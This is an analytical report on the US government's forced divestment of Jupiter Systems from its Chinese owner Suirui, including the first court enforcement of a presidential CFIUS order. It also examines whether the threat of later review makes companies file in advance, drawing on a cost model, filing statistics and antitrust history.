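HieFo had a new owner 60 days after the President ordered it to divest. The President ordered Suirui to divest Jupiter Systems on July 8, 2025, but Suirui still had not sold the company 13 months later. A divestment order does not itself transfer ownership, so the owner has to find a buyer and agree on a price. If it doesn't, the government must decide whether to give it more time, fine it or sue. The government gave Suirui more time twice, then went to court to enforce a presidential divestment order for the first time.

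### What Suirui had to do

The order gave Suirui 120 days, until November 5, 2025, to give up its interests in Jupiter. These included Jupiter's intellectual property, its unpublished source code and most of its customer contracts, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Unwinding of 2020 Acquisition of U.S. Audio-Visual Technology Company* (2025). As a large exception, Suirui could keep whatever Jupiter's Hong Kong subsidiary, and the Shenzhen company that subsidiary owned, had acquired or created since the 2020 purchase. Jupiter had to give up any interest in those newer assets, presumably so that Jupiter and Suirui would not still share a business after the sale.

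*Divest Order Shows How Security Fears Extend CFIUS Scope* (McBride and Dibble, 2025) lists the other restrictions that applied while Suirui looked for a buyer. Suirui's staff immediately lost the right to access Jupiter's source code, technical information, computer systems, records and American premises unless CFIUS approved. Jupiter had seven days to block that access in a way that satisfied CFIUS. The order also required weekly certifications and allowed inspections at the companies' US locations, much as HieFo's order did.

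Unlike the HieFo order, which kept outsiders away from the business, the Jupiter order kept out the owner, Suirui. This was possible because Jupiter had its own premises and managers and could, at least in principle, run without it.

As in HieFo's case, CFIUS had 30 days to object to a proposed buyer and could consider the buyer's nationality and any ties to the seller. These conditions prevent a sale to a friendly front company, but they leave the seller with fewer bidders, all of whom know it must sell by a deadline.

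A Jupiter representative told AVNetwork that the CFIUS team on the case had never seen a divestment done in 120 days, and that six or 12 months was normal (*Suirui International Required to Divest 2020 Acquisition of Jupiter Systems*). HieFo sold faster than that, although its order allowed more time than Suirui's.

### How a Chinese company came to own Jupiter

Jupiter makes processors that combine many video feeds on a wall of screens. Two American engineers founded the company in 1981. The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026) traces its history since then. US commanders followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq on screens that used Jupiter's technology. The company later sold to every branch of the military and to a government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. It also sold to police forces in China, long before it had a Chinese owner.

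InFocus, a struggling projector maker with ties to the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn, bought Jupiter in 2015. Foxconn later bought Jupiter itself. The Congressional Research Service dates that purchase to 2017, but The Wire China could not establish when it happened or whether anyone reported it to CFIUS. Suirui, a Beijing video conferencing software company, wanted hardware and an established Western brand. Foxconn had three such brands to sell, and Jupiter was the cheapest. Suirui paid $7.5 million and completed the purchase on February 28, 2020.

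Neither company reported the sale to CFIUS. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Suirui thought the deal was too small to need reporting and that compliance might be too expensive. Philip Ludvigson, a former CFIUS official, said the sale should have raised many red flags, but added that companies knew less about foreign investment screening in 2020.

Suirui announced the purchase in a Chinese securities filing in January 2020, and in May Jupiter issued a press release about its new chief executive and chairman, both of whom came from Suirui. Either document would have shown that a supplier to the US military had new Chinese leadership. Yet CFIUS learned of the purchase only in 2024, according to The Wire China. If that is right, CFIUS was unaware of the deal for nearly all of the four years between the sale and the request for a filing, and spent very little of that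 time on inquiries.

| Stage | From | To | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase to first contact by CFIUS | February 28, 2020 | March 27, 2024 | 49 months |
| First contact to presidential order | March 27, 2024 | July 8, 2025 | 15 months |
| Order to loss of control | July 8, 2025 | May 26, 2026 | 10½ months |

Suirui therefore controlled Jupiter for more than six years, and about two-thirds of that time passed before CFIUS first got in touch. Earlier detection could have shortened this period by years, compared with some months for a faster court in the last stage.

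### Two offers that Suirui refused

CFIUS first emailed a chief executive who had left, and the messages bounced. Officials reached the new chief executive, Jay Xia, the next day. CFIUS asked for a formal notice in March 2024, and the companies filed one in October, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026). CFIUS also sent more than a dozen sets of questions about Jupiter's customers, technology, employees and relationship with Suirui. The companies routinely asked for more time.

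On December 30, 2024, CFIUS told Xia that the purchase posed risks to national security. Jupiter's products were part of military and critical infrastructure systems, and a hostile owner might use them to reach data or disable the systems. Suirui's connections made this more worrying. China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Defense Department has designated a Chinese military company, held 8.9 percent of Suirui and could appoint a director. In 2019 Suirui was also Integrity Tech's largest supplier of technology for detecting software vulnerabilities. The United States later sanctioned Integrity Tech, a Beijing firm, for allegedly supporting state-sponsored hacking.

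At that point CFIUS was still willing to let Suirui keep Jupiter. Its proposed mitigation agreement would have made Suirui a passive owner with restricted access to Jupiter's products, data and systems. It would also have required Jupiter to have US citizens as its top executives, have independent auditors check its cybersecurity, and publicly disclose its foreign ownership. The companies rejected these terms. In January 2025 CFIUS rejected their notice because they had answered follow-up questions late, and they refused to file again.

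The Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, then opened a review on April 7, 2025. More than five years had passed since the deal closed, so under CFIUS's rules only the chair could still do this. During the review, CFIUS decided that conditions were no longer enough and offered to discuss terms for Suirui to give up Jupiter voluntarily. Suirui refused again, and the President signed the order 92 days after the review began.

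Suirui's own conduct is the most likely reason that conditions that might have worked in December had become inadequate by the summer. A mitigation agreement depends on an owner that answers questions and keeps to the terms, and by then Suirui had stopped answering questions. The Department of Justice does not point to a new danger that would explain the change.

### The search for a buyer

Jupiter began carrying out the order within a week. It started looking for a buyer and cut off system access for Xia and another executive, Tong Yongbo, who both also worked for Suirui. At least eight US officials visited Jupiter's California headquarters in August, and officials from the Treasury and the Defense Department met weekly with the companies.

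In September Suirui asked for another 90 days and received 60. On January 2, 2026, the government extended the deadline to February 3, bringing the total extension to the 90 days Suirui had first requested. It said it would consider a further extension only if Suirui produced a term sheet for a complete and acceptable sale by January 20. Suirui missed both dates.

Jupiter talked to at least three companies from the United Arab Emirates without success. An American company, NanoLumens, proposed to pay a little less than $10.5 million, according to court filings, and Suirui turned it down. But NanoLumens's chief executive described the contact as exploratory discussions that never became formal negotiations. Price may not have been the main obstacle, since the reported offer was well above the $7.5 million Suirui had paid. Matt Pestana, Jupiter's senior director of operations, testified that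 Suirui did not think Beijing would approve a sale to an American company.

So the Chinese government also had a say in the sale. Suirui's founder, Shu Cheng, told US officials in December that the company reported each meeting with them to the Chinese authorities and had to satisfy both countries' rules. In another email, Shu wrote that Beijing was watching Jupiter as closely as a Hong Kong group's proposed sale of Panama port assets, which Beijing had refused to approve. Shu had reason to exaggerate the difficulty, because it excused the delay. But if the account is accurate, CFIUS preferred an American buyer and Beijing was likely to refuse one, which would explain why Jupiter spent months talking to Emirati companies.

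The order was also damaging the business that Suirui had to sell. Jupiter had assured AVNetwork that the divestment was not affecting its manufacturing or sales, but by October Pestana was telling CFIUS that the Air Force had suspended purchases because of the order. At one point Xia reported that Jupiter had only enough cash for two more weeks. The Defense Department resumed buying in December. A company with about 30 employees that depends on government customers can't easily survive several months of hesitation from them, and each such month lowers what a buyer will pay.

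### The first enforcement suit

On February 9, 2026, six days after the final deadline, the Department of Justice sued Suirui and Jupiter in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to declare that they had violated the order, to bar Suirui from owning or controlling Jupiter, to order the sale, and to transfer Suirui's holdings to an independent fiduciary until a sale took place. Section 721 has allowed the Attorney General to bring such a suit since 1988, but none had done so before. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Takes Unprecedented Action to Enforce CFIUS Divestment Order* (2026) points out that in the few earlier court cases about CFIUS, companies challenged the government.

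A lawsuit can take years, so the government also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It wanted a receiver, an outside manager answerable to the court, to run Jupiter in the meantime. To get the injunction, the government had to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it.

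Both sides accepted that courts cannot review the President's national security findings, and that Suirui had not divested. Suirui and Jupiter's main defense was that they had been denied due process. The Ralls decision had established that the government must show an owner the unclassified evidence against it and give it a chance to answer. CFIUS had sent the companies letters that set out its concerns and summarized the evidence, but they argued that a summary was not enough.

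The government replied that the district court could not consider this defense. Section 721 sends legal challenges to CFIUS actions to the D.C. Circuit, and the government argued that this included challenges raised by a defendant. The companies read the provision as covering only lawsuits an owner brings. They also cited a recent Supreme Court statement that barring defendants from contesting the legality of orders enforced against them raises serious due process questions.

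On May 26, 2026, Judge Amir Ali ruled that the companies could raise the defense but that it would probably fail. CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence it relied on, and the companies had been able to respond. CFIUS began using such letters after *Ralls*, and no court had assessed them before, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026). The ruling is only a prediction of how the case will end, so the companies can still try to show that they were entitled to more.

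The dispute over irreparable harm concerns how dangerous Suirui's ownership was. The companies pointed out that the sale had closed six years earlier and that the government had shown no harmful act since. They also argued that the government would have moved faster if the threat were imminent.

Ali held that the government's assertion of irreparable harm was not sufficient by itself, but concluded that the evidence supported it. Someone could introduce vulnerabilities into Jupiter's hardware or software and exploit the data on its customers' systems, and Chinese law could require Suirui to help the Chinese government obtain information. Because the risk came from Suirui's control, the U.S. government did not have to prove misconduct. On the delay, Ali found that officials had pursued an orderly divestment and sued promptly after the last deadline passed.

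That is a fair answer for the period after CFIUS became involved. The earlier years don't help the companies much either, since the government could hardly act on a deal it had not noticed. The companies have a better argument: part of the Defense Department bought Jupiter processors for a military installation in December 2025 and again in March 2026, after the government had filed its suit. Its buyers evidently thought the equipment was safe enough to install. They may have been relying on the access restrictions, and a purchasing office does not decide national security policy. Still, the purchases are hard to reconcile with a danger so urgent that only a change of control could contain it.

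Ali accepted that appointing a receiver might disrupt Jupiter's business, but noted that Suirui had "extensive opportunities to divest" and was partly responsible for the consequences. More monitoring or more time would have left Suirui in control. Appointing a receiver was also milder than the forced sale Congress had already authorized.

### What the receiver could and could not fix

The court appointed Bradley Sharp of Development Specialists, a restructuring firm. The next day Sharp told Jupiter's employees that he had taken over, and suspended Xia and Tong. Suirui kept its shares but lost control of the company. Jupiter Systems (2026) assured customers on May 29 that it was operating as usual.

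Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order* that the two companies appealed within days. On June 3 Ali refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. A week later the companies filed their answer to the lawsuit, repeating the due process defense and adding a claim that the government was taking their property unlawfully. The D.C. Circuit is considering whether Ali was right to appoint a receiver, and the district court is still considering whether to enforce the divestment order.

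Jupiter may not last long enough for either court to finish. On June 17, Sharp reported that Jupiter's cash would run out by mid-July. In August, The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026) described the dispute as unresolved and the company as close to bankruptcy.

The receiver took Suirui out of day-to-day control, which the government had said was its most urgent need. But a bankrupt Jupiter would be bad for the United States too. The Army uses Jupiter software in 40 of its systems, and if the company closed, the military might have nobody to repair or update it. Freshfields argues that voluntary divestments are usually faster and preserve more of a company's value, partly because they happen in private, and that the government therefore has an interest in finding a commercially reasonable solution. The firm advises companies on CFIUS matters, so it has an interest in recommending negotiation.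 The Jupiter case still supports its argument, because nearly everything that went wrong with the business happened after the order became public.

### How often Presidents have ordered a sale

Published counts of presidential orders differ. Cleary Gottlieb called the Jupiter order the tenth to block a deal after a CFIUS review. The Wire China called it the seventh to unwind a deal. McBride and Dibble called it the fourth against a deal that nobody had reported.

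Most of the difference arises because the sources counted different things. Four of the ten orders stopped deals that had not closed: the proposed takeovers of the chip equipment maker Aixtron, the chip companies Lattice and Qualcomm, and U.S. Steel. That leaves six completed deals up to July 2025, and The Wire China may have reached seven by including HieFo, whose order came six months later. The six were the aircraft parts maker MAMCO, Ralls's wind farms, the hotel software company StayNTouch, the video app Musical.ly, a cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming, and Jupiter. The Chinese state company that bought MAMCO in 1989 had notified CFIUS before closing, but the other five buyers had not, so the count of four seems to be one too low.

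These cases are too few and too different to give a reliable average time for a forced exit. The March 6, 2020, order on StayNTouch had terms much like Jupiter's, according to McBride and Dibble. The 2024 order on the mine concerned a site within one mile of a strategic military installation, as the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes.

The Musical.ly case shows that an owner can delay divestment for years. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the app in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and the government never sued to enforce it. In 2024, Congress passed a separate law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. ByteDance handed control of that business to a joint venture in January 2026, more than five years after the order, and kept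 a minority stake.

*DOJ Files First-Ever Complaint to Enforce Presidential Divestment Order in CFIUS Matter* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, suggests that enforcement suits are rare because companies typically comply. Many probably do, but the absence of earlier suits doesn't prove it, because the government did not sue ByteDance either. CFIUS can also fine an owner that disobeys, though a fine leaves the owner in control.

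Other owners have sold their holdings without a presidential order. The Chinese company Kunlun sold the dating app Grindr in 2020 after CFIUS objected to its ownership. There is no complete public count of such sales.

### What a sale returns

A sale would give Jupiter's new owner the shares, the right to appoint managers, the customer contracts and control over who can use the company's systems. Suirui could no longer learn anything more or influence future products. This would almost fully remedy some risks. For example, if the worry about a cryptocurrency mine is that its owner could watch a nearby base, most of the danger ends when the owner leaves.

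Jupiter is a harder case, because much of the worry is about information. Former and current employees disagree about how much Suirui obtained. Sidney Rittenberg Jr., the chief executive until late 2023, told The Wire China that Shu wanted Jupiter's software code and sales data, and that he refused because Suirui's dealings with Chinese state companies and the military would endanger American customers. He resigned after Shu demoted him. Justin Shong, head of sales until 2024, said Jupiter was "pretty well firewalled" from Suirui in the early years, but that Suirui gained access to the entire system, including code and sales data, after Xia took over in February 2024. Pestana, however, told the court in a declaration that Suirui had monitored Jupiter's finances but had not tried to access or change its engineering, software or technical data.

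None of the three is a neutral witness. Rittenberg left after a quarrel with Shu, Shong describes himself as loyal to Rittenberg, and Pestana was working for a company that Suirui still controlled. But two people employed by Suirui clearly had access to Jupiter's systems until July 2025, about 15 months after CFIUS first made contact. No public account mentions any interim measures from CFIUS before the President's order. If Shong is right, Suirui gained its fullest access only weeks before CFIUS first made contact, and kept it for most of the time officials were asking questions.

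No public evidence shows that Suirui used Jupiter to spy on or sabotage anyone. When a lawyer asked in court whether there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, CFIUS official Sarah Oldham said she could not discuss it without getting into classified information. Her answer leaves open whether there was a breach and how serious it was. Some customers had their own protection. The Air Force, for example, used a Jupiter processor in a system kept separate from the wider internet, which would have made remote spying much harder.

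If Suirui did copy the source code, selling Jupiter would not erase the copy. Suirui must certify that it has complied with the order, but inspectors have the right to enter only locations in the United States, so they could not check a server in Beijing. A new owner could rewrite the most sensitive parts of the software, which would gradually make an old copy less useful. It could do less about customer data, because a record of which agency installed which equipment may stay accurate for as long as the equipment is in use.

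Suirui would also keep what it built in Shenzhen. Jupiter's subsidiary there grew from no staff in 2020 to 33 by 2023, most of them in hardware research and development, and after the purchase it applied for 11 Chinese patents on display screens and video processing. The order lets Suirui retain the assets that the subsidiary acquired or created in that time, which would seem to include the patents. The companies told CFIUS that most of the subsidiary's employees had no access to Jupiter's software code, but they had worked for years on the same kind of product, and a divestment order could not remove what they had learned.

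Selling Jupiter would not remove the equipment it sold to customers before the order. Under Suirui, the number of Chinese-made parts in Jupiter's products rose from two to more than 20. Shong attributed the increase to a new line of monitors manufactured in China, and said Jupiter still assembled its processors in California. That is an ordinary commercial explanation, and nothing public suggests that anyone tampered with the parts. If someone had, customers would still have to find and replace the faulty equipment after Jupiter changed owners.

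## Whether the threat of a later order makes companies report in advance

Suirui reportedly thought its purchase of Jupiter Systems was too small to report. Six years later, a court-appointed receiver was running Jupiter. If other buyers take this as a warning, many dangerous deals should reach CFIUS before closing, and the government will rarely have to undo one. If they don't, review after the fact will work only as well as the government detects unreported deals.

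### What a company weighs

Filing takes time and money. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of 45.4 days to close notices at the first stage and 82.8 days to close those that went through an investigation. These averages exclude days when funding lapses stopped the clock. A company that filed that year could have lost months to a shutdown, a delay it would have avoided by not filing. Foreign buyers also need certified translations and personal details of their directors, officers and larger shareholders, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026).

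In return for filing, a company can get safe harbor, which the law firm A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* calls the only way to insulate a closed deal from future scrutiny. Declarations, the short form of filing, have become a less dependable way to get it, since CFIUS cleared 66 percent of them in 2025, down from 78 percent the year before. A company that doesn't file saves the expense but risks a later order.

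A simple formula shows when that risk is large enough to make a buyer file. It uses five quantities:

- g is the chance that a review, early or late, ends with the government blocking the deal.
- p is the chance that CFIUS calls in a deal that nobody filed.
- B is the buyer's loss if the government blocks the deal before closing.
- U is the buyer's loss if the government undoes the deal later. It is usually larger than B, because by then the buyer has paid for the business and invested in it.
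- c is the cost of filing.

A buyer that files pays c for certain and loses B with probability g, so its expected cost is c + gB. A buyer that stays silent loses U only if CFIUS calls in the deal and the government then blocks it, so its expected cost is pgU. Filing is cheaper when pgU is greater than c + gB, which is the same as:

g(pU − B) > c

Suppose c is 1, B is 10, U is 40 and g is 0.5. If p is 0.5, the left side is 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, which is more than 1, so the buyer files. If p is 0.1, the left side is 0.5 × (4 − 10) = −3, so the buyer stays silent. The break-even point is p = 0.3.

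The table gives the left side of the formula for three buyers. Each files only if its number is greater than 1.

| Chance that CFIUS calls in an unfiled deal (p) | Fairly safe buyer (g = 0.2) | Risky buyer (g = 0.5) | Very risky buyer (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.2 | −3 | −5.4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

At p = 0.5 the threat works as a government would want. The riskiest buyer has the most reason to file, and buyers with less than a 10 percent chance of being blocked don't file. At p = 0.1 the riskiest buyer has the least reason to file. pU is now 4, less than B, so the bracket is negative and a higher g weakens the reason to file. A very risky buyer expects to lose its deal if it files but will probably keep it if it stays silent, and the small chance of a bigger loss later doesn't outweigh that.

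None of the three buyers files at p = 0.1, but real companies sometimes have other reasons to file, such as a lender that insists on clearance. If clearance is worth an extra 2 to every buyer, only those with less than about a 17 percent chance of being blocked will file. CFIUS would then spend its time reviewing mostly harmless deals and would not receive the ones it most needs to see.

### What the formula leaves out

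The formula uses the same p for every deal, but CFIUS screens for risk, so it should be more likely to call in a dangerous deal than a harmless one. The chance is presumably much higher than average for a Chinese purchase of a military supplier, though CFIUS took four years to ask about Jupiter.

Delay also weakens the threat. A buyer may discount a loss that is six years away, and it collects the profits in the meantime. If it wanted the technology, it may have copied everything useful in the first few months, so it would lose much less by giving up the company later. The threat is therefore weakest against a buyer that wants to take something from the company and leave, which is one of the kinds of buyer CFIUS has most reason to worry about.

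A forced sale isn't always a financial disaster, either. Semtech paid nearly 12 times as much for HieFo as HieFo had paid for EMCORE's chip business. Not all of the difference was profit, but a buyer that knows of this case may estimate U to be much lower than the lawyers' warnings suggest.

The seller also has a say in whether to report, since the parties to a deal submit a CFIUS filing jointly, as HSF Kramer notes. But U falls mainly on the buyer, because the seller has its money once the sale closes. The President's order on Jupiter, for example, cost Foxconn nothing. A seller with two similar offers has reason to choose the one that will close sooner, so a buyer that insists on filing may lose the deal.

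The formula also leaves out mitigation agreements, which conclude many reviews. Conditions on ownership burden the buyer whether CFIUS imposes them early or late. If the buyer would face the same conditions either way, not reporting the deal at least postpones them. The Treasury has noticed that closing a deal affects negotiations. Its 2024 rule, published in the Federal Register, lets the staff chairperson set a deadline of as little as three business days for answering proposed conditions, because some parties had been "relatively less motivated" to respond promptly. Commenters on the draft said this problem was greatest with closed deals.

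Two considerations, however, would make companies file more often than the formula predicts. A company can't know g or p, and many would pay to remove even a small chance of losing a business they have spent years building. A large public company may also worry about its reputation with CFIUS, since it will probably have other deals to file. Both considerations matter less to a buyer that was set up for a single purchase.

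### What the filing figures show

CFIUS reviewed or assessed 347 filings in 2025. The law firm Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics and Trends* attributes filings partly to the mandatory filing rules and partly to companies' wish to reduce the risk of a later review. The total doesn't show how many filings came from the second motive, which is the one relevant to whether the threat of a later order makes companies report in advance.

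The total also includes some deals twice. Morgan Lewis subtracted 37 notices that companies withdrew and refiled in the same year, and 36 declarations after which CFIUS asked for a full notice. That left about 274 distinct deals, slightly fewer than in 2024. The firm calls this a rough estimate because CFIUS doesn't publish the number.

Besides the 51 mandatory declarations, an unknown number of the notices were mandatory, since companies can meet the requirement with either form. CFIUS counted 166 filings that year for acquisitions of critical technology companies. If that count is complete, the other 181 filings could have been mandatory only if a foreign government had a substantial interest in the investor. Most of them can't have met that condition, because so many came from private companies in allied countries. So many companies probably file without having to, and safe harbor is the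 obvious reason.

It is harder to say whether the threat has grown. The Treasury set up its team for unreported deals in 2020, when companies made 313 filings. The total rose to 440 in 2022, then fell to 325 in 2024, although the team was still working. The number of foreign investments also changes from year to year, and the mandatory rules took their current form in 2020, so neither change is good evidence for or against deterrence. Declarations increased by 24 in 2025, but mandatory ones accounted for 15 of those, according to figures from the law firm Pillsbury. The Jupiter order came only in July of that year, so any effect it had on other buyers would show up mostly in the 2026 figures.

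A better test is whether the deals that companies file include risky ones. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country, although refiled notices inflate that figure. CFIUS adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 notices. Companies withdrew 58 notices during an investigation, in most cases after CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a national security risk. In seven cases they abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they rejected the ones it proposed.

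These figures rule out the worst case in the formula, in which only harmless deals are filed. Some of the risky filings may have been mandatory, and CFIUS had requested a few of the others. But it requested only nine filings on unreported deals that year, too few to account for all the filings that ran into trouble. Many buyers with a real chance of a bad outcome filed without a request from CFIUS. Calculating a compliance rate would require the number of similar buyers that did not file, and CFIUS knows only about those it has caught.

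### Fines for missing a mandatory filing

CFIUS can fine a company that misses a mandatory filing, but not one that stays silent about a deal it had no duty to report. Since December 26, 2024, the maximum fine has been $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Before that it was $250,000 or the value of the deal, according to *CFIUS Finalizes Regulations to Increase Penalties* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

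For missed filings, the change therefore affects only deals worth less than $5 million. The maximum for a $100 million purchase is still $100 million. One commenter questioned the need for the increase where the deal's value could already serve as the limit. The Treasury replied that a higher maximum would deter violations better, and that the value of some deals is too low a limit. Only the second argument works for missed filings, and it is a good one. The EMCORE chip business, for example, cost less than $3 million.

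A fine can fix the weakness in the formula, because CFIUS can impose it even if the deal turns out to be harmless. Let F be the fine a buyer can expect if CFIUS calls in its deal. Not filing then adds pF to the buyer's expected cost, so the buyer files when g(pU − B) + pF exceeds c. With p at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, a buyer with no chance of being blocked files if F is above 10. The risky buyer files only if F is above 40, which is as much as it would lose if the government undid the deal, and the very risky buyer files only if F is above 64. F might be that large if the fine were tied to the value of the deal, but only if buyers expected CFIUS to impose it.

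So far CFIUS has given companies little reason to expect a fine for failing to file. US Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* lists nine fines from 2018 to 2024, none of them for a missed filing. The largest, $60 million, went to T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. Another company paid $990,000 for twice failing to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. The law firm White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments* notes that CFIUS had by then found missed filings but had never fined anyone for one.

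CFIUS has instead sent some of these companies a letter stating that they broke the rules. The letter imposes no fine but may count against them if they commit another violation. The Treasury says it has used such letters for first-time failures to file that did no harm to national security and had little potential to do so. CFIUS formally found two violations of this kind in 2025 and one in 2024. A&O Shearman saw no sign of a fine in the 2025 cases, though Pillsbury cautions that CFIUS may have imposed penalties without disclosing them.

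One argument for leniency is that heavy fines would discourage companies from reporting their own missed filings, as some do now. But a company that knows it has missed a filing and expects only a letter if CFIUS finds out has little reason to fear a fine, and more reason to fear what CFIUS might do about the deal itself.

Fines for disobeying an order to sell have also been small. In 2023 CFIUS fined one party $200,000 and another $100,000 for missing divestment deadlines in their mitigation agreements, even though both had repeatedly violated other terms. The Treasury took account of the COVID pandemic in both cases, and of the second party's small size. Still, the owner of a profitable business might willingly pay $200,000 to keep it for several more months.

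### What lawyers advise

Law firms tell clients to take the threat seriously. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) warns that the small number of filings CFIUS requests "should not be mistaken for low risk". The firm advises parties to assess the risk before closing and, if they decide not to file, to keep the record that supports that decision. Morgan Lewis suggests writing a short memorandum at the time, because it is easier to defend than an account reconstructed after CFIUS gets in touch.

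This advice is some evidence that the threat works, since it makes companies consider national security before they buy. It also shows that well-advised companies often decide not to file. A memorandum doesn't give them safe harbor, and the government doesn't see it unless it asks the company, but it may help persuade CFIUS that they acted in good faith.

A&O Shearman even suggests that a company may sometimes do better to wait for a formal request than to file as soon as CFIUS first contacts it, because so few inquiries lead to a request. Law firms earn fees from filings and have a reason to exaggerate the danger of not filing, so this suggestion deserves more weight than the warnings. It is also sound, because more than 80 percent of the 2025 inquiries led to no filing, and a company that receives a request can still file and obtain safe harbor if CFIUS clears the deal.

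Waiting lowers the cost of silence for a deal that is probably harmless. A buyer with a dangerous deal gains something else, which is more time in possession. Suirui, for instance, controlled Jupiter for another 15 months between CFIUS's first contact and the President's order. (An AI developer deciding whether to submit a model before release might make a similar calculation.)

### Why merger control moved to advance notice

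American merger law offers a longer record. It prohibits mergers that harm competition, and for decades the government enforced it largely by suing companies that had already merged. Rivals still merged, often quietly, hoping their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone found out. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* calls these deals "midnight mergers", the name used at the time.

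In the formula's terms, the companies were betting on a low p and a low U. They tried to avoid notice and made a breakup so impractical that a court might not order one. The second tactic is a problem for any system of review after the fact, because companies can use the time before discovery to make the remedy less practical.

Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. The government kept its power to sue over completed mergers, but it no longer had to find the large ones by itself. Smaller deals are exempt because the agencies have limited staff. The exemption covers most deals, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021).

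The exemption leaves small mergers under the older system. They are still illegal if they harm competition, and the government can still sue, but the companies don't have to report them in advance.

### What happened when smaller mergers became exempt

In 2001 a change in the law raised the reporting threshold to $50 million, which moved many mergers from advance notice to the older system at once. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) gives the old threshold as $10 million in assets, while *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* gives $15 million. By either figure, companies no longer had to report mergers just below $50 million.

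*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change to measure how much companies had been responding to advance review. Among deals that would have been reportable under the old rule but were exempt under the new one, it compared mergers between competitors with other mergers from 1994 to 2011, a method called difference-in-differences. A boom or a recession should affect both kinds of merger, so if the trend changes for only one of them after 2001, the reform is a likely cause.

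Exempt companies save the cost of filing, and that alone might encourage more deals. The comparison also accounts for this possibility, because the saving is the same whether a funeral home merges with a rival or buys a bakery, but only merging rivals have much to fear from antitrust officials.

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply compared with other mergers. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates that there were 324 additional mergers between competitors a year. Over the ten years after the reform, these mergers consolidated about $53 billion of output.

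Whether the agencies investigate a merger still depends heavily on whether it is above the reporting threshold. In 2020 companies reported 1,637 mergers and the agencies investigated 169 of them, about 10 percent, according to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*. They investigated about 8.4 percent of the mergers no more than $50 million above the threshold. Mergers just below it can't have very different effects on competition, yet the agencies investigate almost none of them because nobody reports them.

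Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that Wollmann had counted mergers without showing that they harmed anyone. Some may have made the companies more efficient. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the reform damaged competition, but it weakens the finding about deterrence much less. Whether the extra mergers were good or bad, companies went ahead with them only once they no longer had to report them in advance.

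Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis clinics partly answers the criticism too. Exempt mergers there almost completely escaped enforcement, reduced local competition and lowered the quality of care. Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis may be an unusually bad case, since patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it. But even a tenth of the estimated benefits would be 20 times the cost.

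Wollmann's study is the best evidence on whether a threat can replace advance notice, and it is discouraging. The government had the same legal power over small mergers after 2001 as before, but it became less likely to use it, and companies changed their behavior in response.

### The FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases

The government can still sue to undo a merger that companies reported in advance, because merger clearance has nothing like CFIUS's safe harbor. Facebook, now called Meta, bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC cleared both purchases at the time, according to Media Confidential (2025), but sued to undo them in December 2020.

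The case took almost five years. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint, and the FTC filed a new one in 2021. Boasberg denied a motion to dismiss it in 2022 but warned that the agency might "face a tall task down the road", according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. After a six-week trial, he ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025.

The FTC had sued under a provision that allows injunctions against a company that is breaking the law or is about to. Boasberg therefore required the agency to prove that Meta had monopoly power in 2025, whatever its position when it bought the two apps. The FTC argued that a past violation might still be harming competition. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) reports that Boasberg rejected this argument because the agency needed to show current or imminent harm.

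By then TikTok had become a major rival, and Meta had spent $4 billion to launch its own short videos in response. The FTC asked the court to exclude TikTok and YouTube from the market. Boasberg included them and therefore found that Meta was not a monopolist. The FTC said afterward that it was considering its options.

The ruling leaves open the possibility that the purchases did harm in 2012 and 2014 by removing two companies that would have become strong competitors. No court can now observe what would have happened without the purchases. A long delay can therefore protect a company even if the government was right to worry, because evidence of the original harm loses legal force as the market changes. A company that expects this has less reason to fear a later lawsuit.

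### Where the comparison fails

CFIUS has a much easier legal task than the FTC. The FTC had to persuade a judge that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling. The President needs only credible evidence of a possible threat to national security, and courts can't review that judgment. In the Jupiter case, the government won an injunction despite a delay of more than five years. The threat of a later order is therefore more credible in a CFIUS case than in an antitrust case, at least once the government has found the deal.

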